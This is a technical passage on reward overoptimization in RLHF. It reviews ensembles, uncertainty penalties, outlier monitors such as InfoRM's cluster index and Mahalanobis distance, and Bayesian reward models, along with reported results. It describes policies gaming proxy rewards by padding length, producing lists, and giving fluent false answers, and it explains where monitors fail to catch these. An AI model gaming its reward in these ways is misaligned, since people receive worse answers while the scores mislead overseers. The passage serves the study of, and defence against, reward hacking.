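The final layer of a neural reward model is linear in the embedding it receives, even though the whole model is not linear in its input. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses this embedding to measure how similar a new response is to the preference data, and penalises the policy where the uncertainty is high. This takes little compute, because with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, $V$ has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the parameters of even a small language model. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods account for the limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in the embedding itself. For example, if the embedding places a true and a false answer at the same point, the width between them is zero.

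### Disagreement between reward models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. This resembles the use of ten models to find wrong labels in HH-RLHF, but here the models score the policy's new responses.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the result of each method for three invented responses, with a variance multiplier of 0.5.

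| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4.0 from all five, all wrong | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the first because of a single outlying score, but the other two rules don't. All three rank the last response highest, and the models make the same mistake on that response.

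Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels. They trained the five proxies in each ensemble from the same pretrained model on the same data, but with different random seeds. In best-of-$N$ selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules did not overoptimize with or without flipped labels, but the mean did when labels were flipped. Compared with a single 44-million-parameter proxy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them.

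Reinforcement learning was harder to control. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied between the 25, but when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

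They also added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two rewards towards zero. This makes the models' scores comparable, since each model could otherwise add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In best-of-$N$ selection on the Reddit summaries, the responses they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. After reinforcement learning, evaluation with a separate language model that had not trained on that data showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model.

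Even the most varied ensembles didn't prevent the long summaries or the lists, because every member scored them highly. On a third task, news summaries rewarded for factual accuracy, all the models gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate the same way.

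*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves why adding more models can't solve this. As an ensemble grows, the policy optimised against its mean score approaches the policy for the members' expected reward, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. That is the best policy under the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but any bias they share remains. Suppose each model scores a response 0.5 too high because of a shared bias, and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the score is still 0.5 too high. Disagreement between the models reflects only their independent errors.

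The theorem doesn't justify any particular ensemble size, because the constant in its error bound can be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of 0.1, the constant can reach about 5 billion. The theorem also concerns the plain mean, which was the weakest of the three rules in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

Later ensemble designs need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including ensembles whose members share one large model and differ only in their final layers, and others that add a small set of separate weights for each member. It reports that the second kind was more effective against reward hacking, another name for overoptimization. Sharing most of the model may save computation but reduce the variety that made Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles work.

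Newer evaluators seem to have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the judgments of several language models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. The model seemed to have found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

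### Outliers inside a reward model

Monitoring can also use the reward model's internal representation of each response. Miao, Zhang and colleagues designed a reward model for this purpose in *InfoRM* (2024). It compresses each response into a short list of randomly sampled numbers. To remove features unrelated to people's preferences, its training loss penalises any information in the list that doesn't help predict the preference label.

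In this compressed space, the responses that looked overoptimized mostly lay far from those of the original model. Miao and colleagues turned this into a cluster separation index. They group the optimised policy's responses into clusters $C_i$, find the centre of each, and measure its distance $d_i$ to the nearest response from the original model:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in the cluster. If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them break away to form a second cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 590. In one training run against a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It remained much lower when the policy was trained against InfoRM.

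Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a distance for every response. With $s$ for a response's compressed representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the original model's responses, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This distance has the same form as the confidence width. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the reference responses hardly vary. If those responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so a developer can flag responses at distances that less than 1% of reference responses would reach. The policy's outlier measure is the share of its responses that are flagged. About 10 of 1,000 ordinary responses would be flagged by chance.

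Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as overoptimized had much larger distances than the policy's other responses. Straight-line distance and cosine distance didn't separate the two groups. Outliers in a standard reward model's representation weren't reliable signs of overoptimization, so a developer who uses a standard reward model would have to train a second one as a monitor.

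Miao and colleagues also subtracted this distance from the reward during training. With Llama 2 7B on the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy 57% of the time and a policy trained with InfoRM and an ordinary KL penalty 13% of the time. The advantage was much smaller on the harmlessness prompts, at 30% to 24%.

However, both scores measure distance from the original model's responses, and those may lie outside the preference data. In the 2024 simulations, the original model generated the compared responses, so its responses were similar to those in the preference data. In the experiments with HH-RLHF, the compared responses came from Anthropic's models, but the policies started from other models. If the original model writes in a style that annotators never compared, the outlier measure treats that style as normal.

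### Do the scores rise before the gold reward falls?

The best evidence that these scores detect harmful responses comes from Coste and colleagues, because they had a gold reward and changed only how the policy used the ensemble. Penalising disagreement stopped the gold reward from falling in best-of-$N$ selection, so the models must have disagreed more about the responses that caused the fall. However, their setting was favourable because the flipped labels were random and didn't include mistakes that annotators share.

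Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement between reward models during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they had pairs of reward models rank five new summaries of each post. The rankings became less similar as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Overoptimization was also most visible in policies that had moved far from the original model. These results support a link between disagreement and falling quality, but they do not show which came first.

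The graphs in the InfoRM papers are weaker evidence about timing than they appear. Miao and colleagues emphasise that both indices jump just as outliers appear, but this is almost true by definition because the indices measure outliers. The independent evidence comes from GPT-4, which checked the responses for known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. GPT-4 could therefore miss a new kind of overoptimization, and so would any comparison between its judgments and the indices. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its monitor has some delay, although it proposes using the index to stop training early.

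An early warning would also have to be more informative than the KL divergence, which usually rises throughout training and needs no extra reward model. Almost any measure of change in the policy will correlate with a later fall in gold reward, so the warning should be tested on whether it identifies when the fall happens across different prompts and training runs.

Developers who can obtain some gold scores have another option. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in gold reward from optimal training against a proxy can be calculated from the original model's responses alone:

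$$\text{change in gold reward} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the gold reward, $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The fraction is how much more likely each response would become after training. If experts scored a sample of responses, a developer could estimate the gold reward for several values of $\beta$ before training and see where it starts to fall.

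In tests that used the same reward model for training and scoring, the estimates usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. They need more responses when $\beta$ is small, because a few high-scoring responses dominate the result. The method is weakest for strongly optimised policies, where a warning matters most, because the sample will rarely contain the unusual responses that such a policy may learn to produce.

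### Errors that look safe

All these scores can miss a misleading feature if it is common in the preference data. Suppose annotators made 1,000 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of length, and usually chose the longer one because it contained more information. The fitted reward for an extra unit of length is 0.5, with a confidence width of 0.03, so the policy learns to add empty sentences and the scores do not flag them.

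| Extra length | Fitted reward | Width | Reward minus width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 10 units | 5.0 | 0.32 | 4.68 |
| 50 units | 25.0 | 1.58 | 23.42 |

The width increases as the responses get longer, but the reward increases in proportion, so the penalty never offsets the added reward. A linear model cannot represent length ceasing to be useful beyond the range that annotators saw. The members of an ensemble trained on the same pairs would probably all learn the same weight. Measuring distance from the original model's responses would at least flag the longest answers, but it would also flag long answers that were better.

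Fluent false answers are even harder to detect. They can match good answers in the training data in length, style and subject, so they may not be outliers unless the representation captures whether their claims are true.

Some researchers try to keep misleading features out of the reward instead of detecting their effects later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the reward as $\theta^\top\Phi$, where $\theta$ measures how strongly each hidden factor is present in a response and $\Phi$ gives the factors' weights. All of these values are non-negative, and the prior favors most of them being close to zero. The model learns a probability distribution for each value, so it can represent uncertainty about both the response and the weights.

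The table compares its accuracy in percent with that of other reward models based on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs. The middle column shows accuracy on comparisons that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs | Helpful, honest, harmless | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.2 |
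| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 83.6 | 72.5 |

The Bayesian model is much better than the ensemble here but only slightly better than InfoRM on RewardBench. With the newer Gemma 2 and 400,000 pairs, InfoRM led on that benchmark, 80.7% to 79.5%.

Duan and colleagues' reward model also relied less on length than the standard model. They tested this on pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for theirs. They report that in best-of-$N$ selection, their model's score continued to follow the gold reward where the standard model's did not.

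Their results from reinforcement learning are less convincing. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight general benchmarks for their two trained policies. But the individual results in the same table give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and about two-thirds of the larger of these gains comes from one trivia benchmark. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of responses, two experts preferred the first policy in 51% of their judgments and its starting model in 31%.

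These experiments test the quality of the Bayesian model's rewards, not whether its uncertainty rises on overoptimized responses. There is little reason to expect it to rise when the misleading feature is common in the preference data. A thousand comparisons that favour longer responses make a Bayesian model confident about the weight on length, just as they narrow the confidence width.
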